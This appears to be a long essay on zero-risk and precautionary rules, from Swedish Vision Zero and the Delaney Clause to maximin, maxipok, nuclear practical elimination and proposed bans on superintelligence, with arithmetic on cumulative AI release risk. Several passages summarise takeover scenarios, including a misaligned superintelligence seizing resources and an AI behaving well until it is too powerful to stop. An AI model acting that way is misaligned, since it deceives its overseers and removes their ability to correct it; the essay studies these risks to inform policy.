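In 1997, 541 people died on Swedish roads. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official Swedish statistics, gives 203 deaths in 2025, the fewest since the Second World War. This 62% fall slightly overstates the improvement, because the official count has excluded suicides since 2010. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025), a summary by the Swedish Transport Administration, gives 21 suicides in traffic in 2024. Adding 21 deaths to the 2025 figure would make the fall about 59%.

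Britain is a good comparison because its road death rate in 1997 was almost the same as Sweden's, at a little over 6 per 100,000 people, and it did not adopt Vision Zero nationally, though London did. British road deaths fell by 57%, from 3,599 in 1997 to 1,556 in 2025, according to Road Safety GB. So most of Sweden's improvement could probably have happened without a zero target. Since 2015, however, deaths have fallen faster in Sweden, by about a fifth compared with 10% in Britain.

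Other countries also fail to show a simple pattern. The figures below are for 2025, except that the American ones are for 2023.

| Place | Road deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 203 | 1.9 |
| Norway | 111 | 2.0 |
| Great Britain | 1,556 | 2.3 |
| Finland | 180 | 3.2 |
| European Union | about 19,400 | 4.3 |
| United States | about 40,900 | 12.2 |

Norway has had a zero goal since 2000, but MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026) reports that road deaths there rose from 87 in 2024 to 111 in 2025. Finland also has a zero goal, but preliminary figures in Statistics Finland's *Statistics on road traffic accidents 2025, December* put its road death rate well above Britain's. The European Union hopes to get close to zero by 2050, but according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*, most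 member states are not on track even to halve deaths and serious injuries by 2030.

Sweden has also missed some of its own interim targets. The first was to halve deaths to 270 by 2007. Rosencrantz noted that there were still 440 in 2005, and warned that Sweden could replace the target with a less ambitious one if it missed it. In 2007, 471 people died. A later target of 220 deaths by 2020 was easier to reach, and Sweden met it with 204 in the first year of the pandemic. The current target is at most 133 deaths by 2030, which would require deaths to fall by another third in five years.

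Helsinki has come closest to showing that zero traffic deaths are possible. *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* (Heinz, 2025) reports that nobody died in traffic in the city of almost 690,000 people between July 2024 and July 2025. A city engineer gave most credit to speed limits of 30 km/h, which apply on more than half of the streets. Helsinki also has 60 fixed speed camera sites and has invested in public transport. In ROADPOL's *Helsinki Achieves Zero Road Deaths in 12 Months*, the president of the European Cyclists' Federation says that no single measure explains the result.

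Luck probably helped too. Four people died in Helsinki's traffic in 2024, the last of them in July. If four deaths a year is normal, a given year has about a 1 in 55 chance of passing without one. Europe has many cities, so a few of the safest would occasionally have such a year by chance. A year without deaths can also still include serious harm. In 2019, nobody died while walking or cycling in Helsinki, but *Achieving Vision Zero*, a case study by Transport for London, reports at least 20 serious injuries.

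Traffic deaths in New York fell steadily after 2014 and then jumped during the pandemic, according to Motor1's *This city went a year without a traffic death* (2025). The city still had 251 in 2024. The national death rate rose between 2014 and 2023, so New York may have done better than it would have without the policy, but the city is so different from the rest of the country that the comparison is weak evidence.

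Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues describe two more systematic studies of targets. Rune Elvik, a road safety researcher, compared Norwegian counties in the 1980s and found that those with highly ambitious numerical targets reduced their accident rates the most. Wong and colleagues examined 14 countries that adopted numerical targets between 1981 and 1999 and found that road deaths fell significantly overall afterwards.

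These results suggest that ambitious targets help, but places that set them may already have cared more about safety and spent more on it. The studies also tested numerical targets in general, so they cannot show that aiming for zero works better than aiming to halve deaths.

Researchers can be more confident about the effects of particular measures. Central barriers prevent head-on collisions whatever goal the government has adopted, and safer cars and better emergency care have saved lives in countries with and without zero targets. Swedish officials may have built some barriers because of Vision Zero, but nobody can observe how many they would have built without it.

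### The Delaney Clause

The United States has tried a zero-risk rule for food additives. Under the Delaney Clause, which became law in 1958, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it, no matter how small the risk or how large the benefits.

The rule seemed manageable in 1958, when scientists knew of few such chemicals and could detect only fairly large traces of them. Then laboratories learned to find much smaller traces, and tests on rodents identified many more substances that caused cancer at high doses. In 1977, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it had caused cancer in rats, but Congress kept it on sale. Scientists later concluded that saccharin causes these tumours through a process that does not occur in humans.

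The FDA also tried to make an exception for trivial risks. A similar clause covers dyes, and the agency wanted to approve two used in cosmetics. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled that Congress had not allowed any exception. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food.

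The clause could even make food more dangerous by keeping a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using an older one that was worse. In 1996, Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them.

The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025, the FDA used it to withdraw approval for the food dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats, even though the agency said the way it does so does not occur in humans.

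Defenders of the clause can say that it was simple and that companies could not weaken it by producing favourable estimates of the risk. Little is lost, too, when the banned product is only a dye. The clause's main weakness was that it required regulators to ignore whatever would replace the banned product. Vision Zero avoids this problem because it lets officials compare measures and choose the one that saves the most lives.

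A similar rule for AI might ban any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even slightly. As tests improved, they would probably detect some of this ability in most of the capable models, including some that added almost nothing to what people could find in a library. Regulators would then have to ban all of these models or create an exception, as the FDA tried to do.

### Zero-risk bias and displaced harm

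Psychologists have found that people value eliminating a risk more than the harm prevented would justify, a tendency called zero-risk bias. In 1993, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther asked people to rank plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one of which caused eight cancer cases a year and the other four. Two of the plans prevented six cases a year in total. A third prevented only five but eliminated all the cases at the site that caused four. Of those who answered, 42% ranked the third plan above at least one of the others, although it would leave one more person with cancer each year.

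The same bias could affect spending on AI safety. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, removing a developer's last 1 in 100,000 of risk would prevent 80,000 expected deaths. If the same money instead cut a less careful developer's risk from 10 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, it would prevent 400,000 expected deaths, but neither developer would have eliminated its risk.

Eliminating a harm sometimes has benefits that even a large reduction would not. In 1953, the World Health Organization dismissed a proposal to eradicate smallpox as unrealistic. When it began a coordinated international programme in 1967, the disease was still killing about two million people a year. The last case occurred in 1978, and countries could then stop routine vaccination. If cases had fallen by only 99%, countries would have had to keep vaccinating people indefinitely. Removing a hazard can also mean that nobody has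 to trust an estimate of a small remaining risk.

Smallpox was unusually suitable for eradication because the virus survives only in humans. Guinea worm disease fell from 3.5 million cases in 1986 to about 30 a year by 2017, but scientists have found the parasite in dogs and frogs, so it may keep returning. Dangerous AI capabilities may be more like guinea worm than smallpox, since one developer can recreate a capability that another has removed.

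Aiming for zero harm in one area can also increase harm in another. Elvik argued in 1999 that eliminating road deaths could cost so much that deaths from other causes would rise. Part of his argument was that safety spending makes countries poorer and that people in poorer countries die younger. Hansson and his co-authors reply that nobody can reliably estimate how many deaths a loss of income causes, and that safety rules also create business for some companies. But their reply does not solve the simpler problem that a government cannot spend the same money on crash barriers and hospitals.

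Eliminating one source of harm can directly increase harm elsewhere. Some factories claim "zero discharge" because they release no waste water, but they may dry the waste and send it to a landfill, which can leak. American schools with zero-tolerance drug rules have punished children for carrying medicine, and one 11-year-old boy died because his school did not let him bring his asthma inhaler. An AI developer could likewise cut its own risk to zero by withdrawing a model, but its customers might then switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

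## The view that catastrophic and irreversible harms need a stricter rule

Someone can accept trade-offs over food dyes, roads and factories but refuse any that put human survival at risk. On this mixed view, the developer should reduce ordinary risks as far as is reasonable but must rule out the worst outcomes, even if that means not building the model.

People usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. After the explosion at Flixborough, for example, Kletz could explain to other engineers how to avoid another. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, which is one reason to treat the worst outcomes differently.

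International law already rules out some dangers instead of managing them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat certain risks as intolerable. But landmines usually kill only a few people at a time, so the scale of a disaster can't be the only reason for prohibiting something.

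### Jonas on gambling with humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case for a stricter rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He had argued in an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, that modern technology gives people powers for which traditional ethics has no precedent. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, summarises Jonas's new principle as a requirement that people act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of true life on earth.

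Jonas accepted that everyone gambles with other people's interests to some extent, since any action can accidentally hurt someone. But he thought nobody may stake everything other people have just to make those people's lives better. He made an exception for averting a supreme evil, so a leader may risk a nation's existence in a war to save it from destruction, but not to make it richer or more glorious. His reason was that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

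Jonas held, however, that no one may gamble with humanity's existence. He thought that an individual might have a right to commit suicide but that humanity does not. If he is right, even the unanimous consent of all 8 billion people could not authorise the release of an AI system that might cause extinction. This is stricter than the view of most rights theorists, who usually allow people to waive their rights.

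Jonas also recommended a "heuristic of fear", giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. He argued that a large project can fail in more ways than it can succeed, and that evolution works in small steps that leave room for correction, while technological change comes in large ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, critics reply that people who keep discounting evidence on one side will end up with false beliefs. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by believing what the evidence supports but requiring less proof of danger before it acts than a scientist would before publishing.

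Jonas's rule is hard to apply when inaction is also dangerous. Suppose the developer's model might cause human extinction but might also prevent it by stopping an engineered virus. Humanity's existence is then at stake whether or not the developer releases the model, so a rule against ever staking it seems to forbid both options. Jonas could answer that a developer that withholds its model isn't staking anything, because the danger comes from the virus. But then his rule, like the contractualist case against a risky release, depends on the distinction between creating a danger and failing to remove one, which many consequentialists reject.

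### The paralysis objection

Critics make the same complaint about precautionary principles in general. Under these principles, people should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved that it is real. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists went further at the 1998 Wingspread conference, saying that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

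The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. If a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, it must also refrain from regulating, because regulation creates risks too. A ban on powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe, but people might die without the medicines that AI would have discovered, so the principle, taken literally, would forbid both releasing the AI and banning it.

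Defenders reply that hardly anyone wants to apply the principle to every possible risk. Most versions cover only severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equally severe. Many defenders also exclude fanciful dangers. Hopster explains that an imagined disaster must be minimally plausible before it justifies precautions, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement".

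These limits rescue the principle in many cases. Banning a food dye, for example, could not plausibly lead to mass death. But the limits help less with AI, where either allowing or banning development may plausibly lead to catastrophe. A superintelligence might kill everyone, and a ban might push its development into secret military projects. People who want a stricter rule for AI therefore need a way to compare two catastrophic dangers.

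### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The simplest rule for avoiding the worst is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule, called maximin, can be too cautious. Suppose one option is worth either 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another is worth either 15 or 5. A person following maximin would choose the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

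In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that maximin is nevertheless reasonable when four conditions hold. He adapted them from John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of a just society.

1. Nobody can say with any confidence how likely the outcomes are.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
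4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks these conditions explain why people buy insurance and why governments should act on climate change. They would not cover a developer that knew its model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, because maximin is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. But most such figures for AI are closer to guesses, so developers often meet that condition.

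Most of the disagreement is likely to be about the possible gains. People can easily do without a model that would only write advertisements, but few would say they cared little about the gain from one that would save 10,000 lives a day. Jonathan Aldred suggests that the condition holds whenever an outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. This would cover extinction however many lives the model saved, but it assumes that no gain could outweigh extinction, which consequentialists dispute.

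Catriona McKinnon defends maximin on grounds of justice instead. Her example is climate change, where the worst result of taking precautions is wasted money, while the worst result of taking none is a planet on which humans can barely survive. She argues that no generation may impose on later ones conditions that it could not accept itself and that would make justice impossible. This argument applies well to an AI that would permanently disempower people, but less well to extinction, because no later generation would exist to suffer the injustice.

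Gardiner's principle applies only when at least one option has an acceptable worst outcome, so it doesn't lead to paralysis. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, think that in climate policy every option could usually end in catastrophe, in which case the principle doesn't apply. Rawls imagined one person choosing between two clearly defined options. With climate change, many governments have to act, nobody knows in detail how to run the world's energy system without carbon emissions, and the measures taken may carry catastrophic risks of their own.

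Their objection applies more to a worldwide ban than to a single company's decision about whether to train a model. Not training is a clear option for the company, and the worst outcome of that choice is probably acceptable unless the model is needed to avert a disaster. A worldwide ban is much more like climate policy, because it would require many governments to cooperate and could go wrong in many ways.

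Even cautious people can disagree about which option is the cautious one. Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that iron acetate might save. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical will save the lake, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. It will also do some harm to animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. The worst outcome is a loss of 17 if the chemical is added and 12 if it isn't, so doing nothing is the maximin choice.

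Under a rival rule, minimax regret, people compare how far each option could fall short of the best available choice and pick the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. If the iron acetate would have saved the lake, doing nothing is 7 worse than adding it. If it is useless, adding it is only 5 worse than doing nothing, so the rule leads to adding it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Supporters of minimax regret reply that lost benefits should count too. Like the iron acetate, an AI that might save humanity from other threats could help, make no difference, or make things worse.

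*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. The first is that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as though the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is that bad outcomes deserve extra attention even when people know how likely they are. If the first reason is right, a developer could earn permission to release its model by testing it until the risk estimate was reliable. If the second is right, a reliable estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk might still not be good enough.

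Some philosophers doubt that there is one correct precautionary principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle fits people's intuitions about the central cases. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation together fit those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

### Sunstein's two principles

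Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but supports precautions against particular kinds of harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes one principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones.

When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or serious it is, Sunstein thinks they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody can recall them once other people have copied them. Publishing would bring £100 million of benefits if the model is harmless, but it has a 5% chance of causing £1 billion of damage instead. The expected value of publishing now is £45 million. If a year of testing would cost £10 million and show whether the model is harmless, the expected value of waiting is £85 million, because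 the developer would publish only a harmless model.

Consequentialists can accept this reasoning because it follows from ordinary expected-value calculations. It also avoids paralysis, since regulators compare what they give up to keep the option with what it protects. But precautions can be irreversible too. A country that closes its AI laboratories may not be able to reassemble the teams, and a permanent ban might be as hard to undo as a release.

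For catastrophic harms, Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst case. He thinks people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that politicians tend to delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. He would still have regulators consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create. This makes his principle more practical than Jonas's, but less strict. It would require the developer to spend a great deal on safety, but not always to stop.

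### Bostrom's maxipok rule

Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In a 2013 article on existential risk, Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb, not a principle that holds without exception.

Bostrom contrasted it with maximin. Nobody can rule out extinction, so every option has the same worst outcome. He joked that under maximin, everyone should therefore start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Gardiner's restriction to realistic outcomes weakens this criticism, but the criticism still applies when several options carry a realistic risk of extinction.

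Maxipok avoids paralysis because it compares probabilities. Suppose the safeguarded model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction but would reduce the chance of extinction from engineered viruses by 3 in 100,000. Under maxipok, the developer should release it, because humanity's overall chance of survival improves. If the model carried the same risk and would cure cancer but not affect any other threat to humanity's future, the developer should withhold it, because the lives saved wouldn't make an OK outcome more likely.

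But the rule can also encourage developers to race. Suppose a careless competitor is about to release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. If a careful developer could prevent that release by releasing its own model first, at a risk of 1 in 100,000, maxipok would require it to do so. If the competitor released its model anyway, the total risk would rise to about 11 in 100,000. Every developer has an incentive to believe that it is the careful one and that its release will hold the others back. Jonas's rule is less open to this self-deception because it forbids gambling with humanity, even to prevent someone else's worse gamble.

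Under maxipok, even a war that killed a billion people would count as OK if civilisation later recovered. Bostrom doesn't regard such a war as acceptable in the ordinary sense, but anyone who wants a strict rule against mass death needs more than maxipok.

### Practical elimination in nuclear safety

The philosophers' rules don't make clear how an engineer would show that a design complies. Nuclear regulators have had to work this out. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) describes their approach for new reactors.

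The standard requires designers to practically eliminate only those accidents that could cause an unacceptable release of radioactive material and that nobody could mitigate by reasonable means. Such a release might happen too early for measures such as evacuation to be fully effective, or be so large that protective measures limited to a certain area and period would not be enough.

The designers start by listing every sequence of events that could lead to such a release, including accidents during refuelling and in the pools that hold used fuel. They may not omit a sequence just because it seems unlikely. For each one, they must then show either that it is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

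The IAEA prefers proof that an accident is physically impossible, but says that designers can provide it only in very specific cases. The laws of nature must prevent the accident without relying on operators or on equipment that has to switch on. For example, designers can give a reactor core physical properties that automatically suppress any surge in power. In some heavy water reactors, the tubes that hold the fuel would burst early in a severe accident and release the pressure, so the core could not melt under high pressure and spray molten material into the surrounding building.

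Other accidents remain possible. If the steel vessel around the core burst, the building meant to contain the radioactivity could fail soon afterwards. The manufacturer must therefore choose suitable materials and make the vessel as free of defects as possible. Designers must understand how any remaining defects could grow, and operators must monitor for leaks and inspect the vessel throughout its life.

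Even if the designers calculate that the core is very unlikely to melt, they still have to assume that it will and protect the containment building against the consequences. Calculations of probability can support the engineering evidence but cannot replace it. If the designers do rely on probabilities, they have to add them up across all the accident sequences and show that the total stays within the target. The plant still needs an emergency plan.

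Despite its name, practical elimination often means reducing a risk to a very low level and having strong reasons to believe the estimate. It resembles Smith's proposal that people may impose a risk only if the harm would be abnormal enough to need a special explanation. The AI developer would likewise have to explain what prevents the catastrophe and why those barriers would not all fail together. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 would not be enough, however carefully calculated.

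The standard doesn't cause paralysis, because it restricts only the people who want to build a reactor. But like the Delaney Clause, it doesn't account for what would replace the thing it forbids, such as a coal plant in place of the reactor.

AI developers would also have trouble with the first step. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify in advance how their systems might fail. Developers of the most capable AI systems cannot, because those systems have many uses and operate in open-ended environments. A developer that cannot list the ways its model could cause a catastrophe cannot show that it has eliminated them all, so it would not be allowed to build the model under the nuclear standard.

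### Refusing to build

In December 2024, 38 scientists reached this conclusion about another technology when they warned in *Science* about mirror life. The molecules in living things, such as the amino acids in proteins, mostly come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could cause lethal infections across many species and spread through ecosystems.

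The scientists said that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not think engineering the bacteria to depend on a laboratory would make them safe enough. Some of the scientists had hoped to build mirror cells. The scientists wanted research on individual mirror-image molecules to continue, because such molecules could be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce.

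Mirror life meets Gardiner's conditions unusually well. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is, but the worst outcome is unacceptable and the scientists found it realistic. Society would also give up little by not creating mirror bacteria, because they were probably at least a decade away and chemists can make the useful molecules without them. Advanced AI differs because companies already earn money from it, its possible benefits are much larger, and there is no agreement on where safe development ends.

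In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI. They wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The safety condition puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It doesn't clearly require them to eliminate all risk, since scientists might call a system safe even if it had a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. The condition about the public is closer to the rights-based view, because it would keep the ban in place even if every scientist thought the risk was worth taking.

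Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more drastic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train an AI until it performs well instead of designing its goals directly, so it may end up with goals that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would have reasons to take resources that people need, and people would be unable to stop it. Developers could not correct their mistakes, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

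Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI. Governments would monitor large collections of advanced computer chips and ban research into more efficient ways of building AI. They would also need to be willing, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre operating in breach of the treaty.

Their argument doesn't need a special rule for catastrophes. They think extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, and a consequentialist who agreed would also want to stop. The dispute is mainly about the facts. For example, the philosopher William MacAskill has objected that they rely too much on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, developers may be able to learn from failures in weaker systems. A precautionary principle matters more to someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible,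 as the developer in the running example does.

### The case against a ban

One common objection is that a ban has to define what it forbids. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that the October 2025 statement was too vague to turn into policy. He also asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one. The mirror life case shows that scientists can sometimes judge a danger without creating it, but in that case they could draw on centuries of experience with ordinary bacteria. If experiments on weaker AI systems cannot show whether a superintelligence would be safe, the condition for lifting a temporary ban might never be met, which would make the ban permanent.

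Others think a ban would fail because some countries would cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. But that treaty had no inspection system, and supporters of an AI ban want inspections. Large data centres are also easier to find than biological laboratories, though this would help less if developers learned to train dangerous models on fewer chips.

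Strict enforcement creates a different danger, because a body with the power to monitor the world's computing could abuse that power. If governments allowed only a few approved projects, those projects might also gain control over everyone else. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They preferred to make society more resilient, for example by improving its defences against cyberattacks. Resilience is a sensible aim for harms from which people can recover, but it is less of an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think no defence would work against a superintelligence.

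A ban might also make the eventual release more dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, support a long-lasting ban on advanced AI but warn about one that only stops companies from deploying it. Investors could keep funding research while they waited for the law to change. When the ban ended, companies would suddenly release very capable systems that nobody had tested gradually in the real world. This is a good reason for a ban to cover research too, but that could stall work on making AI safe.

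Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that people will support a ban until AI has hurt them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have suggested that preventing small AI accidents might increase the risk of extinction, because without a warning the public would see no need for a ban. They propose using accidents to build support for one. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so there might be no useful warning. They would rather use public anger about job losses, and they consider speeding up automation to provoke it.

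Both proposals show how a strict rule against catastrophe can weaken people's protection against ordinary harm. If preventing extinction takes priority over everything else, letting accidents happen or letting workers lose their jobs can seem justified. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that such strategies are "ethically dubious" and that mass unemployment could help authoritarian parties or create more people willing to misuse AI. Someone who holds the mixed view can avoid these strategies by insisting that the developer's duty to reduce ordinary risks still applies, but must then accept a somewhat higher chance of extinction if the strategies would have worked.

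A ban would delay or prevent whatever good the technology would do, a loss that Bostrom measures in lives. Supporters can reply that a conditional ban only postpones most of the benefits, whereas extinction would destroy them all. This reply is stronger for humanity as a whole than for a person who is dying now and may not live to see the postponed benefits.

### Where the line falls

Anyone who wants a stricter rule for some harms has to say which ones. Irreversibility alone is too broad a test. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves on. A single road death is as permanent as any other death. Sunstein suggests two more useful meanings. A decision may be irreversible because it removes options people might want later, or a loss may be irreversible because it destroys something unique and irreplaceable. Human extinction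 is irreversible in both senses.

LSE's *Risky Business* proposes reserving precaution for dangers that could spread and cause total, irreversible ruin, not those that stay local. A factory explosion can destroy only what is nearby, whereas mirror bacteria could reproduce and keep spreading. An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be more like the bacteria, even if it harmed few people at first.

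The IAEA's threshold depends on whether emergency measures could still protect people, not on a fixed number of deaths or amount of radioactivity for all countries. This is less arbitrary than picking a number, because past that threshold prevention is the only protection. The threshold can also move, so a disease that once counted as catastrophic might no longer do so after scientists developed a vaccine.

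Defining the strict rule's threshold as a number of deaths produces strange results. Suppose the rule applies to disasters that kill at least a million people. It would forbid a release with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing exactly a million people, or 10 expected deaths. A release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 999,999 people, or about 1,000 expected deaths, would fall under the ordinary rules. Those rules might forbid it too, but the developer could at least argue that the benefits were worth the risk.

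Defenders can say that many useful lines are arbitrary in this way. Nobody becomes mature overnight at 18, but the law needs an age for voting. That defence works better when little depends on which side of the line a case falls on. Here, one more death would turn a risk that developers may weigh against benefits into one they may never take.

Extinction is a more natural threshold for the stricter rule, because nobody can recover from it. But that threshold would exclude a disaster that killed 7 billion people. It would also be unclear how to treat a society that had permanently lost control of its future, since people rarely know at the time that a loss is permanent. The rule must also distinguish realistic dangers from fanciful ones, and philosophers have not agreed on where to draw that line.

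Regulators could avoid the sudden jump with a sliding scale that demands more caution as the possible harm grows, as the Dutch guidelines for industrial sites do. If regulators extended those guidelines to the deaths of all 8 billion people, the limit would be one such event in about 64 billion trillion years. No developer could show that its model met that limit, so for extinction the sliding scale would work like a prohibition.

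## What small chances of catastrophe add up to, and whether they can be known

Even if every release stays within a strict risk limit, a catastrophe can become likely in the long run because a developer and its competitors will keep releasing models. Suppose each release has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, regardless of what happens with the others. The chance that one release causes no catastrophe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* releases cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

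At four releases a year, the developer in the running example will release 200 models in 50 years. Without the safeguard, the total risk over that time is about 2%.

| Risk per release | Chance of catastrophe in 200 releases | Releases until a catastrophe is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | about 69,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | about 690 |
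| 2% | 98% | 35 |

Häggström uses this reasoning to warn against applying the Faust parameter to one release at a time. If Altman may accept a 2% risk from GPT-5, he may presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies may accept it for their own models. Häggström says that humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after a few dozen releases, and by the formula this happens at the 35th.

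The formula assumes that the releases are independent, which they may not be. Imagine an even chance that current training methods are completely safe, and an even chance that they give every release a 2% risk. The next release then carries a 1% risk on average. If 200 releases each carried an independent 1% risk, humanity would have a 13% chance of surviving them all. Here the chance is 51%, because there is an even chance that none of the releases is dangerous. Risks with a common cause add up more slowly, but the next release still carries the same 1% risk. The common cause is a reason to find out whether the methods are safe before using them for many releases.

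### Existential security

If the risk per release never changes, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, shrinks towards zero as releases continue, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. People have a chance of avoiding one indefinitely only if they keep reducing the risk.

Let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on be the chance of a catastrophe in each year, given that none has happened before, and suppose that each is below 1. People have some chance of surviving forever if and only if the sum of these risks is finite. Because 1 − *p* is never larger than *e*^(−*p*), the chance of surviving every year is at most *e* raised to minus the sum, so it is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year total less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that year cannot exceed this total, so people who survive through that year have at least an even chance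 of surviving every later one. They have some chance of getting that far because only finitely many years come first, each with a risk below 1.

If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. If it falls by a tenth each year, the risks add up to 10% and the chance is about 90%. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, it falls too slowly to prevent catastrophe. The sum of the risks is infinite, so catastrophe is still certain eventually.

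The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential security" to mean a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord argued that reaching this state should be humanity's first priority. He estimated the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, with AI responsible for a large part of it. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 every century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years.

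The philosopher David Thorstad has used similar arithmetic to challenge the idea that reducing extinction risk now has enormous value. If the risk is 20% every century, humanity will survive four centuries on average, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. If the risk is 10% every century, doing so would raise the average from nine to ten. The gain is one century in both cases because the later risks remain. Preventing extinction now would still save everyone alive, but it protects a very long future only if the risk falls afterwards, as Ord thinks it can. Likewise, a developer that makes one release perfectly safe does little for the long run unless it and others can reuse the method.

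Calculating the odds of surviving forever can also be misleading, because in practice only the total risk over the period people care about matters. With a constant risk of one in a billion a year, a catastrophe is certain eventually, but it would take about 700 million years to become more likely than not. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable not long after that.

### A shared risk budget

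Governments could control the total by treating it as a budget. Suppose they agreed that AI releases could create no more than a 1% chance of catastrophe in total. If each release carried a 1 in 10,000 chance, the budget would allow about 100 releases. One developer making four releases a year would use it up in 25 years, and ten such developers would use it up in two and a half. The safeguard would make the budget last ten times as long.

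The developers would have to share one risk budget, because ten developers with a 1% budget each could create a total risk of almost 10%. Aviation regulators similarly divided their allowance for fatal system failures among a hundred types of failure. They could refuse to certify an aircraft that used more than its share, but no regulator has that power over AI developers in rival countries, and each developer would have a reason to use the budget before the others did.

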